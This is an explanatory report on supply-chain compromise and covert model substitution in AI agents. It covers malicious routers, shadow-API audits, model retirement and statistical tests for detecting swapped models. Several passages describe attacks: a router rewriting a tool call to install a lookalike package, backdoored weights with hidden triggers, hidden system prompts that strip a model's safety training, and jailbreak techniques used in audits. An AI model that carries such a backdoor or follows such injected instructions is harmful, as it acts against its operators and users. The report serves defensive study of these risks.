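# Why supply-chain compromise and model substitution remain open problems for AI agents

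## What is an agent made of, and which parts can change without its operator knowing?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files, running commands, sending email or booking travel, and carries them out through software tools. Its operator is the organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does. Most operators rent the model from a provider, a company that serves it over a network, then download the surrounding software from public repositories and connect tools that other firms maintain. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, lists models, tool plugins, search indices, prompt templates and safety filters as parts that may come from separate suppliers, each with its own update schedule.

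In a supply-chain compromise, someone maliciously alters a component before it reaches the operator. In model substitution, the agent is served a different model or version from the one the operator chose and tested. Substitution need not be malicious, and sometimes the operator is given full notice. In both cases, the operator identifies a component by its name, which can stay the same when the component changes. This can happen at many points along the path of a single request.

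### One request, out and back

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build. The agent program on the developer's machine assembles a prompt from its standing instructions (the system prompt), the relevant files, the conversation so far, the task, and a description of each tool the model may use. The remote model can only produce text. As *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains, the model "uses" a tool by writing a call with parameters, and the surrounding software executes the call because it holds the code and the credentials. At this first hop, the operator controls the machine and can log the exact request.

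The prompt then leaves over an encrypted connection, often to a router, an intermediary that forwards requests to one or more providers (many vendors call it a gateway). *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router checks the caller's credential, picks a provider account, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, relays the reply and counts the usage. Companies like this arrangement because they can reach many providers through one address and keep the provider keys in one place. But the router has to end the developer's encrypted session and open a second one to the provider, so during the request it holds every prompt, file and command in readable form.

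An outside company may run the router, or the operator's own IT department may run it on software that somebody else wrote. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works with third-party router software, but Anthropic does not endorse, maintain or audit it. Anthropic has warned customers not to use two releases of one such product, LiteLLM, that contained credential-stealing malware. An operator using somebody else's router can observe only an address, a certificate showing that the address is genuine, and a reply. In the most generic set-up, where a developer points Claude Code at a different address, the program treats the router as Anthropic's own service and, Anthropic acknowledges, cannot determine where the router sends the requests.

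A marketplace router adds another choice that the operator may never notice. OpenRouter resells access to many models, and several providers can serve the same model name. According to its *Provider Routing*, it scores those providers on price, speed and reliability, then picks one at random for each request, with odds based on those scores. A conversation tends to stay with one provider while that provider has its earlier text cached, but two separate tasks sent under the same model name can run on different companies' machines.

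At the provider, the request passes through more software. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists a request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which picks each next fragment of text from the probabilities that the model computes. The model itself consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The provider controls all of it. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), customers normally see only the text of the answer and sometimes a little metadata, such as the probability the model assigned to each word.

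The reply passes back through the router as a tool call, such as a command to install the JavaScript package lodash. A malicious router can replace the package's name with a lookalike. The altered call is well formed, as Xie and colleagues point out, and the agent never receives the original to compare it with. The operator's log will also show the altered command, because that is what arrived. The agent runs the command with the developer's authority. The package manager then fetches code from a public registry, another supplier, and the output goes into the next prompt.

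### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file, is one way to tie a name to particular contents. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 characters for any file, from one line of text to hundreds of gigabytes of weights. The same bytes always give the same string, and changing even one bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An operator who records the hash of a tested package can therefore recompute it next month to check whether anything in the package has changed.

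A digital signature links a file to its publisher. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a value from the file's bytes, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. Nobody can produce a valid value for those bytes without the secret key.

Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether a file is safe. A malicious package has a valid hash, and a thief who steals a publisher's key can produce valid signatures. Both checks also require a copy of the file. An operator who downloads a model's weights can hash them, but one who rents the model receives only its output, and hashing that output doesn't reveal which weights produced it. A provider could sign its replies so that operators could detect tampering by a router, but the signature would identify the provider, not the model. Trusted execution environments, which are parts of a processor whose code and data the machine's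 owner cannot read or alter, are one attempt to let operators verify which model replied.

### Which parts have a stable identifier

The table lists the components that determine how an agent behaves. The container image, in the last row, is the bundle of files and software that a machine uses to start the agent.

| Component | Identifier that stays fixed | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the operator downloads | Hash of the file | Whatever a "latest" link points to |
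| Weights a provider serves | The provider's ID for one exact version | The model behind an alias |
| Numerical precision | At best a label from the provider | The precision actually in use |
| Serving software around the weights | None the operator can check | Filters, sampling, routing |
| System prompt | Hash or version number, for text the operator wrote | Text that ships inside a vendor's agent |
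| Tool descriptions | Hash, if the operator keeps a copy | Text that a remote tool server sends |
| Software packages | Exact version plus hash | Version ranges; dependencies of dependencies |
| Container image | Hash of the image | The image behind a tag such as "stable" |

Of these components, conventional software has the best safeguards. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends fixing ("pinning") every code dependency to one exact version with a verified hash, and operators have long had tools for doing so. The guidance also recommends that developers sign the weights files they pass between teams, because an insider with access to the storage could otherwise alter a model without anyone downstream noticing.

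A model's precision, the number of bits used to store each weight, is harder to know. Providers can use fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers. OpenRouter lets customers filter providers by precision, from 32-bit down to 4-bit numbers, and warns that reduced versions may do worse on some prompts. Its list of precisions also includes "unknown". A customer who sets no filter gets whatever precision the available providers use.

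Tool descriptions are the component operators seem most likely to overlook. They are plain text that the model reads when it decides which tool to call, so changing the wording can change what the agent does. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) notes that such an edit changes no code or package version, and that conventional supply-chain tools do not check tool descriptions.

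An agent can also pick up parts as it works, and no list drawn up in advance will contain them. *SOK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such agents with ordinary programs, whose libraries a developer declares and checks before release. In its example, a travel agent searches for conference hotels in Berlin, reads a blog that promises a corporate discount, then downloads and runs a library that the blog recommends. Nobody vetted the blog or the library, because neither was part of the system when the agent was deployed. Yang and colleagues call this supply chain impossible to enumerate, which is true of an agent free to browse and install at will, but much less true of one that an operator has confined to a dozen fixed tools. Coding agents tend to have more freedom, since installing packages is part of their work.

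### When the name stays and the contents move

A model name can be either a pinned version, which refers to one exact release, or an alias, which the provider can redirect to a different model. The two look much alike. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the alias "sonnet" in Claude Code refers to Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own service, Sonnet 4.6 on Claude Platform on AWS, and Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records four changes between late June and late November to the model behind the name "chat-latest", which the company advises against using in production. Under Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*, the company may silently update experimental and preview models but not models in general release, and its aliases switch to newer models automatically.

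A model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a pinned version. Anthropic treats undated names as aliases for its older models, but as pinned versions since the 4.6 generation. It describes the belief that these newer undated names can start pointing to a different version as a common misconception.

Pinning a model ID prevents some changes but not all. Anthropic promises that the weights and configuration behind a model ID will not change, but says in the same document that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can, occasionally with small visible effects. A larger change came in September 2026, when OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood pictures. It made the fix three days after releasing the models and kept their names the same. OpenAI announced the change and advised customers who send images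 to rerun their evaluations, which implies that test results from the previous three days no longer described the product.

Some suppliers tell operators which model or configuration produced a response. OpenRouter names the exact model in each response, even when the customer asked for an alias, so operators can see in their logs when a new version arrived. OpenAI (2023) described a "system fingerprint", a value returned with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. These values help operators notice unexpected changes, but they don't protect against a dishonest supplier, which can falsify them because it writes them itself.

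### Covert, disclosed and forced substitution

Cai and colleagues give covert substitution an exact form. Write P_spec(y | x) for the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y | x) for the probability that the service does. An honest provider is one for which

P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x that the customer might send,

and substitution has occurred if the two differ for some prompt. The replacement could be a smaller model from the same family, a lower-precision copy, a retrained variant or another company's model altogether. The usual suspected motive is cost, though a provider under heavy load might also reroute requests and say nothing. The definition is strict. Taken literally, the equality also fails after a repair like OpenAI's, when the provider is still serving the model it advertised. It is a test of whether behaviour has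 changed, which is what an operator cares about, and it leaves open whether anybody cheated.

In a disclosed substitution, the supplier announces the change of model. Claude Code does this when a safety classifier flags a request. If the developer is using Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and the request looks like cybersecurity work, Claude Code by default re-runs it on the older Opus 4.8, puts a notice in the transcript and continues the session on that model. Anthropic says that even the first request can be flagged, because it includes material from the developer's project. The notice informs the operator only if someone reads the transcript. An agent working unattended overnight may finish a job on a model that its operator never tested for that job, with the change recorded only in one line of a log.

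In a legally forced substitution, a court or government orders a provider to withdraw or alter a model, overriding any promise the provider made to keep the version stable. Customers may or may not be notified, depending on the terms of the order. As with any other swap, the operator's agent now runs on a different model from the one that was tested.

Unlike all of these, supply-chain compromise involves someone who intends harm, and it can affect any part listed in the table. It can also be a model substitution, as when an attacker replaces a weights file with one that contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

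### The application and what lies beneath it

Operators mostly defend agents with application-layer controls, meaning the filters, permission rules, approval steps, monitors, and logs that they themselves build around the agent. The substrate beneath the application consists of the hardware, the model-serving software, and the systems that build and distribute components.

In the failing build example, an operator might allow the agent to install only packages on an approved list that includes lodash. This rule is an application-layer control that checks the package name in the command against the list. It can work perfectly and still admit a corrupted package, because whether the file delivered under that name is the one its maintainers wrote depends on their build system and the registry that distributes it, both of which belong to the substrate.

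Oswal and Cadeddu make the same point about a far more elaborate control, against their own interest, since their company builds it. The system verifies an agent's identity, checks each action against policy before it takes effect, and signs a record of the decision. They trace one action through it, sending an email to a business partner, and concede that every step would run identically if someone had replaced one of the agent's dependencies the day before. The signed record would accurately show an authenticated agent taking a permitted action, but it would not establish which model, tool descriptions or package versions the agent was using at the time.

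## How and why do models get swapped, and what does a swap do to an agent?

Resellers have the plainest motive for swapping a model, because they can charge for an expensive one and serve a cheaper one. They can save money even if they swap it only partway through a job. Model services keep no memory between requests, so an agent resends the entire conversation every time, and each request is longer than the last. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, measured eight-turn conversations and found that turns five to eight accounted for 79% of the text sent to the model. A reseller that used the advertised model for the first four turns and a cheaper one afterwards would cut its bill by 52–61%. Tian calculated this saving in an experiment and did not observe a reseller doing it.

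### The shadow API audit

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of what resellers serve through "shadow APIs". An API is the interface through which a program sends requests to a model. A shadow API sells access to a closed model in regions where the official provider does not, uses the reseller's own credentials, and does not document where the requests go. People use these services because official access is expensive, or because they live somewhere like China, where OpenAI offers no direct access. The definition excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its routing, and cloud platforms such as Microsoft's Azure.

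To find the services, the team started with papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, ICLR in machine learning and ACL in computational linguistics. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used model APIs, and the code for 21 of those sent requests to a shadow API while keeping an official model name. The team then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, added any new addresses it found there, and repeated the search until it found no more. It identified 17 services, which 187 papers had used, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services. Four had closed by the time the team wrote up its results.

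Between September and December 2025, the team tested three of the services, which it chose for their popularity and range of models and labelled A, E and H. Each offered the same eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one service). The team mainly used a fingerprinting tool, which compares a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed because their answers most resembled a model other than the one on sale. Three more matched the right model, but less closely than usual.

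| Model on sale | Service | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B |

Only some of these mismatches look like cost-cutting. Four endpoints matched small open models that anyone can run cheaply. Two endpoints advertised as DeepSeek-Reasoner, which works through a problem at length before answering, seem to have served a faster DeepSeek model. But four others matched a newer or larger model from the same company as the advertised one, which would make little sense as a way to cheat customers.

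Zhang and colleagues caution that a match supports a conclusion about which model is answering but does not prove it. When they tested the tool on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged genuine ones 3% of the time. At that rate, false alarms would account for about one failure in 24 endpoints, so most of the eleven that failed probably differed from the official service. The model names in the right-hand column are less certain. GPT-5 at services A and E matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet its scores on a mathematics competition were only 2 to 8 percentage points below those of the official GPT-5. A model of that size should have done far worse. The tool compares answers against a limited set of reference models, and neither match was close, so the real model may have been missing from the set.

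The case of GPT-4o-mini at service H is more convincing. The service charged 9% more than OpenAI, and its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. When the team tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored 42.93% on a set of difficult science questions, against 44.61% for the real GPT-4o-mini, so a customer who spot-checked the service with science questions would have seen almost no difference. The gap was wider on the mathematics competition, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%.

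The largest fall in quality came from the Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints at the three shadow APIs, all of which passed the fingerprint test. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly, while the version sold by the shadow APIs averaged about 37%. Scores on a test of legal reasoning fell by 40 to 43 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money, but they couldn't confirm this. The three services agreed with Google's answers at almost exactly the same rate (49.57% to 49.65% of the medical questions), which hints at a common cause that could be a shared supplier, a default setting, or something in the test requests that all three handled in the same way. The MedQA result does not show that anyone served a different model, but it would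 still count as a substitution under the strict definition of Cai and colleagues, because the answers no longer followed the advertised model's probabilities.

Across the 24 endpoints, the team found no relation between a service's price and how much accuracy its customers lost, although a sample that small could reveal only a strong one.

### How common is covert substitution?

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) independently audited ten commercial routers. It trained a classifier to recognise 24 models from answers collected through their official services, then put the same questions to the routers. The classifier recognised 97% of official GPT-5 answers as GPT-5. Of the nine routers that offered GPT-5, four had more than 90% of their answers recognised, close to the official rate, while the lowest three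 had 48%, 35% and 13%. A mid-range score could mean that a router mixes two models or serves the right model with altered settings. One router also charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its own published prices implied.

A reseller's study found far less substitution. BazaarLink Research's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) covers 171 resale endpoints over two weeks in April 2026. Ten of them, about 6%, showed at least one sign of substitution, and only 2 of the 149 with enough data showed it repeatedly. BazaarLink has a commercial interest in how trustworthy this market looks. It also averaged fewer than four test runs per endpoint and counted a substitution only when several kinds of evidence agreed, so it will tend to miss resellers that swap models occasionally. It checked that method on just 18 simulated swaps and 6 genuine models.

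These figures run from about 1% to 46%, and they can't be averaged into a single rate. Zhang and colleagues counted models at three popular services that hide their routing, Lin and colleagues counted individual answers at ten routers, and BazaarLink counted endpoints. None of them drew a random sample of the market. The two academic audits show that some resellers deliver something quite different from what they advertise, and that others are indistinguishable from the official service. Neither audit measured how often official providers covertly swap models, because both used the official services as their standard of comparison.

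### Swaps without a cheat

A model can also change for operational reasons, as when a router spreads one conversation over several suppliers. Lin and colleagues held 25-turn conversations with GPT-4o through ten routers and through OpenAI's own service, recording the OpenAI system fingerprint that came with each reply. OpenAI's service returned a single fingerprint throughout, while eight of the routers returned two or more, and one returned four. Through that router, the model usually failed to recall facts from earlier in the conversation, though it always recalled them on OpenAI's service. Lin and colleagues could not tell whether the router had switched to a weaker model or had silently dropped old messages to save money.

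Weights compressed to lower precision and software faults like OpenAI's image-encoding bug are just as hard to identify from outside. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could not distinguish a compressed copy from a retrained or different version. A product built on another company's undisclosed model is even harder to check, because customers have no stated model to compare it with.

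Safety routing is the best-documented kind of provider substitution, because the provider announces it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a request that the classifiers link to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities goes to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, developers could choose to have flagged requests refused instead. Refusal may be the better setting for an unattended agent, because it stops the job visibly.

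Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions across all users involved a fallback, but the rate for a particular operator depends on its work. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so an agent built for a pharmaceutical laboratory would have run largely on the older model even though its operator had selected Fable 5.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Three days after that release, on 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had given to a small group of security organisations. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they connected, so it shut off both models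 for every customer, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

The government's letter did not detail its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic maintains that the work was routine and that several weaker models could do the same. On 26 June the government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after the Commerce Department had reviewed the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services the next day, but customers who used it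 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds had to wait longer.

Pinning offered no protection here, because the pinned model disappeared. The service also came back somewhat different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and the company warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. An operator that tested a coding agent on 10 June and resumed work on 1 July would therefore have seen more of the agent's requests go to Opus 4.8 under the same model name.

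Customers had had access to Fable 5 for only three days when Anthropic suspended it, so few can have built anything important on it, which probably limited the damage. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider, for the longer term, whether they needed internal controls to establish the nationality of the people using their AI systems.

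### What customers do when a model disappears

In an ordinary retirement, the provider gives operators notice and switches off the old model on its own schedule. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen products built on language models that has had to replace a model in all the affected products roughly every 12 months. Each replacement also means reworking prompts, because wording that works well with one model may work poorly with the next.

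Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for such replacements and matched 5,139 changes to official retirement announcements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the changes that moved away from a retired model came after the shutdown date. In a hand-checked sample of these late changes, 40% repaired something broken, 45% were planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and most of the rest tidied up lists of models. This only partly supports Kim's description of the applications as already failing by then. The search relied on words such as "deprecated" and "shutdown", and it could find only projects that somebody came back to fix. Large companies with private code may well manage better.

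Longer notice seems to help a good deal. Anthropic gave 60 to 76 days' notice for three older models, and 86–98% of the changes came late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before it closed its Assistants API, a service for building agents, and only 13% came late. The length of the notice probably explains only part of the gap, because the closure forced developers to rewrite code instead of just changing a model name, which may have made them plan ahead. The June order gave customers no notice.

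When a model disappears, the agent's requests normally fail, which alerts the operator. About 8% of the genuine replacements in Kim's checked sample came with a description of a failure that the software had hidden. One dog-breed identification app handled the error by labeling every dog a golden retriever. Another project's AI analysis had been failing unnoticed for weeks.

Some operators avoid such outages by sending their requests through software that can switch to a second model automatically. In Kim's data, only 3% of the replacements came from projects that already had such software. It keeps an agent running when a model is withdrawn, but the operator, who would have noticed an outage, might not notice the substitution.

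Few of these developers appear to have checked how the new model behaved. Only 4.5% of the changes mentioned a set of evaluation tests, and 11% added at least one line of code that checks results. Most developers replaced one model name with another, usually the successor that the provider recommended.

### What changes in the agent

A newer model can be better on average and still fail at tasks the old one handled. Suppose an agent resolves 800 of 1,000 customer requests correctly, and after its operator upgrades the model, it resolves 850 of the same requests. The new model might have kept all 800 successes and added 50, or it might fail on 60 requests that the old model resolved and succeed on 110 that the old model didn't.

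This second pattern is common. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. It kept the prompts the same and counted the judgements that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. Moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 produced a regression rate of 22.6%. With one prompt, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while going back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. Agents move to an older model when a reseller substitutes one, or when an operator returns to one after a newer model is withdrawn. Operators also can't easily predict which cases will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tried measures such as the new model's confidence in its answers, and none worked across all the tasks and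 updates it covered.

An agent swapped partway through a job has a further problem, because the new model inherits the old one's history. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, gave agents sequences of related shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks and changed the model about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. To measure how far the new model took on its predecessor's habits, they chose features such as the length of its search queries and calculated

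π = (v_swap − v_new) / (v_old − v_new),

where v_new is the feature's average when the new model works from its own history, v_old is the old model's average, and v_swap is the new model's average after it inherits the old model's history. A value of 0 means that the inherited history made no difference, and 1 means that the new model behaves just like the old one.

In the shopping tasks, the larger of two Qwen models normally talked about budgets and checking its work more often than the smaller one. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. A strong model that took over from a weak one generally performed worse than if it had done the whole sequence itself, even when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures. The larger Qwen model completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks on average with the raw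 history, and 29.9% with a summary instead. Swaps from a strong model to a weak one helped the weak model, which copied the strong one's better habits.

These results suggest that a temporary swap could affect an agent after the original model returns. A coding agent that falls back to Opus 4.8 for an hour and then resumes on Fable 5 would still have an hour of the weaker model's work in its history. Choi and colleagues did not test those models, and the effect may be smaller when the models are closer in ability than the Qwen pair.

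Safety measures don't transfer reliably either. Operators often write safety rules into the system prompt, and models differ in how well they follow them. *SafeRedirect* (2026) tested one such instruction, designed to stop models from producing unsafe content while completing a task. With the instruction in place, GPT-5.2 never gave an unsafe answer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did 17.0% of the time and MiniMax M2.7 did 26.7% of the time. The study did not swap models in a running agent. Still, an operator that had tested the instruction only on GPT-5.2 would have considered the problem solved, and unsafe answers would have returned if a router had silently served MiniMax M2.7 instead.

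Checks that run outside the model, when the agent tries to act, seem to cope better with a change of model than safety instructions in the system prompt. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) compared the two approaches on six models. The instructions gave the stronger models little or inconsistent benefit, while the checks improved every model's score by between 2.8 and 7.7 points and beat the instructions each time. *RAIL Guard* (2026), however, ran 400 scenarios on each of four models and found that the best way to guard an agent's tool calls depended on the model. An operator can reasonably expect an external check to remain useful after a swap, but tests on the old model won't show how useful.

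A swap does not always make an agent more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues tried several known techniques for getting models to answer harmful requests, and rated the answers' harmfulness from 0 to 1. With one technique, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, while the three shadow APIs selling the same model scored only about 0.67. With another, GPT-5-mini at service A scored 0.04 and the official model scored 0.02, both very low. An operator that ran its safety tests through one of these services could have judged the official model safer or more harmful than it is.

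## Can a customer detect a swap by testing the model's answers?

Customers who rent a model can't inspect its weights, but they can study its replies to their questions. Cai and colleagues define an honest provider as one whose service produces every answer with the same probability as the advertised model. Text alone doesn't reveal those probabilities. A language model normally picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently twice, and one strange reply is weak evidence of a swap. A customer has to collect many replies and work out whether the advertised model could plausibly have produced them all.

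*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats swap detection as a hypothesis test that compares P, the distribution of answers from a trusted copy of the model, with Q, the distribution of answers from the service. The tester assumes that P = Q and rejects that assumption only if the observed answers would be very unlikely under it. The test can wrongly flag an honest service, and testers usually cap the rate of such false alarms at 1% or 5%. It can also miss a real swap, and its power is the probability that it catches one. Both rates have to be considered together, because a test that never flags any service has no false alarms but also no power.

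### Names, classifiers and fingerprints

The easiest test is to ask the model its name. A dishonest provider can defeat it by writing the expected name into a hidden system prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that even without such interference, the question can't reveal a change in size, version or precision. A compressed copy of a model, for example, usually gives the same name as the original.

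Text classifiers, like the one in Lin and colleagues' audit of routers, learn to recognise a model from its answers. When Cai and colleagues tried one, it was right about 98% of the time at telling apart models from different families, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, at telling a model from its own compressed version.

Fingerprinting can catch crude swaps, such as the small open model that Zhang and colleagues apparently found behind a service selling GPT-4o-mini. But many fingerprints are poorly suited to detecting a compressed copy, which requires features that change when the model is slightly altered. Their designers choose features that survive small changes, so that they can recognise a model even after someone has retrained it.

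Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, built a more sensitive fingerprint by asking models for random digits and coin flips. Language models are bad at producing random sequences, and their biases differ from model to model. The team reduced each reply to 179 numbers, such as how often each symbol appeared and how long the runs were, and trained a classifier on them. Across 17 commercial models, the classifier identified the right one 68% of the time from a single reply and 98% of the time from 32 replies.

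### Model equality testing

Gao and colleagues wanted a test that needed no list of suspects. They measured the gap between P and Q with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers to the same prompt from the trusted copy, z and z′ are two answers to it from the service, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average over many such pairs. The formula adds the average similarities within the two sets of answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, the average similarity is the same within and between sets, so the result is zero.

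The team computed k by lining up two answers and counting the positions where they had the same token. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two from the service also agree at 12, and an answer from the trusted copy agrees with one from the service at only 10. The discrepancy is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. To learn whether 4 is large, the tester repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the trusted copy and records how large the discrepancy between them is by chance.

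In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues gave models 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue and collected an average of ten answers to each. With those 250 answers, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. A version that compared characters instead of tokens detected every swap to an entirely different model, except within Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three quarters of the swaps between closely related models.

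The team then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI's endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. One Perplexity endpoint's answers differed from those of the real Llama 3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But they were also unusually repetitive, which could come from a changed sampling setting as easily as from different weights. The test can show that two distributions differ, but it can't identify the cause.

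Trivial differences can also trigger the test. Zhu and colleagues ran it on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, and the test reported a mismatch every time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once they restored the space, the test reported a mismatch only 21% of the time.

Cai and colleagues, however, found that the method had weak statistical power on small models, so a provider could compress a small model and still have a good chance of passing the test.

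### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues designed a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester runs a genuine copy of the model locally and has it answer the same prompt 100 times. Each of the 101 answers then gets a score. At every position in an answer, the genuine model ranks all the tokens that could come next, with its favourite first. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear, so an answer full of unlikely words scores high. The tester then finds where the service's answer falls among the local ones:

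r = (number of local answers with a lower score + a random fraction of the ties) / 100

If the service runs the genuine model, its answer is another draw from the same pool, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A different model tends to produce values of r that cluster, often near 1 because it picks words that the genuine model ranks low. After 100 prompts, a standard statistical test checks whether the values are spread evenly.

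The team varied the share of swapped requests from none to all and scored each type of swap by the test's average power over that range. Hidden system prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training scored between 0.86 and 0.90, close to the maximum. Copies compressed to 4 bits scored 0.39 for Gemma, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.64 for Llama. The 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral scored 0.05, which is what false alarms alone would produce.

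Many operators could accept that last failure, since a copy that hard to tell from the original probably behaves much like it on similar prompts. A backdoor is more worrying because the tester doesn't know its trigger. Tests on ordinary prompts might still show that the model has changed. Gao and colleagues retrained a Llama model on computer code and could detect the change in its Wikipedia text after a single pass through the training data. An attacker who made a smaller or more careful change might avoid detection, and detecting a change would not reveal the trigger.

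### Log probabilities

Some services return the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token. These log probabilities carry far more information than the text, and in principle a customer could compare them with those from a genuine copy. But the same model can return slightly different values for the same input. The order in which a computer adds rounded numbers slightly affects the total, and that order can depend on the hardware and on which other customers' requests the server is handling. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks and found that the log probabilities kept fluctuating around their averages (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

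Cai and colleagues have become more pessimistic about this approach. In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, they said that log probabilities offered stronger guarantees than text when customers could get them. In the abstract of the latest version, they conclude that random variation in production systems defeats such methods.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues got much better results by requesting one token many times, averaging the log probability of each candidate token, and comparing the averages from two periods. On 290 altered copies of five small open models, their method scored 0.915 and model equality testing scored 0.670, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost 14 cents with their method and $146 with model equality testing.

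These results conflict less than they seem to because they involve different comparisons. A customer who compares a service's current answers with its recent past answers only has to average out the fluctuations, but one who compares the service with a local copy must also allow for lasting differences in hardware and software, which averaging can't remove.

The bigger obstacle is that only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints the team could reach returned log probabilities. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI does not provide them for its GPT-5 models, Anthropic has never provided them, and Google provides them only for the 20 most likely tokens.

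### Watching for changes over time

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Without confirmation, the team could not say how many changes came from new weights and how many from new server software.

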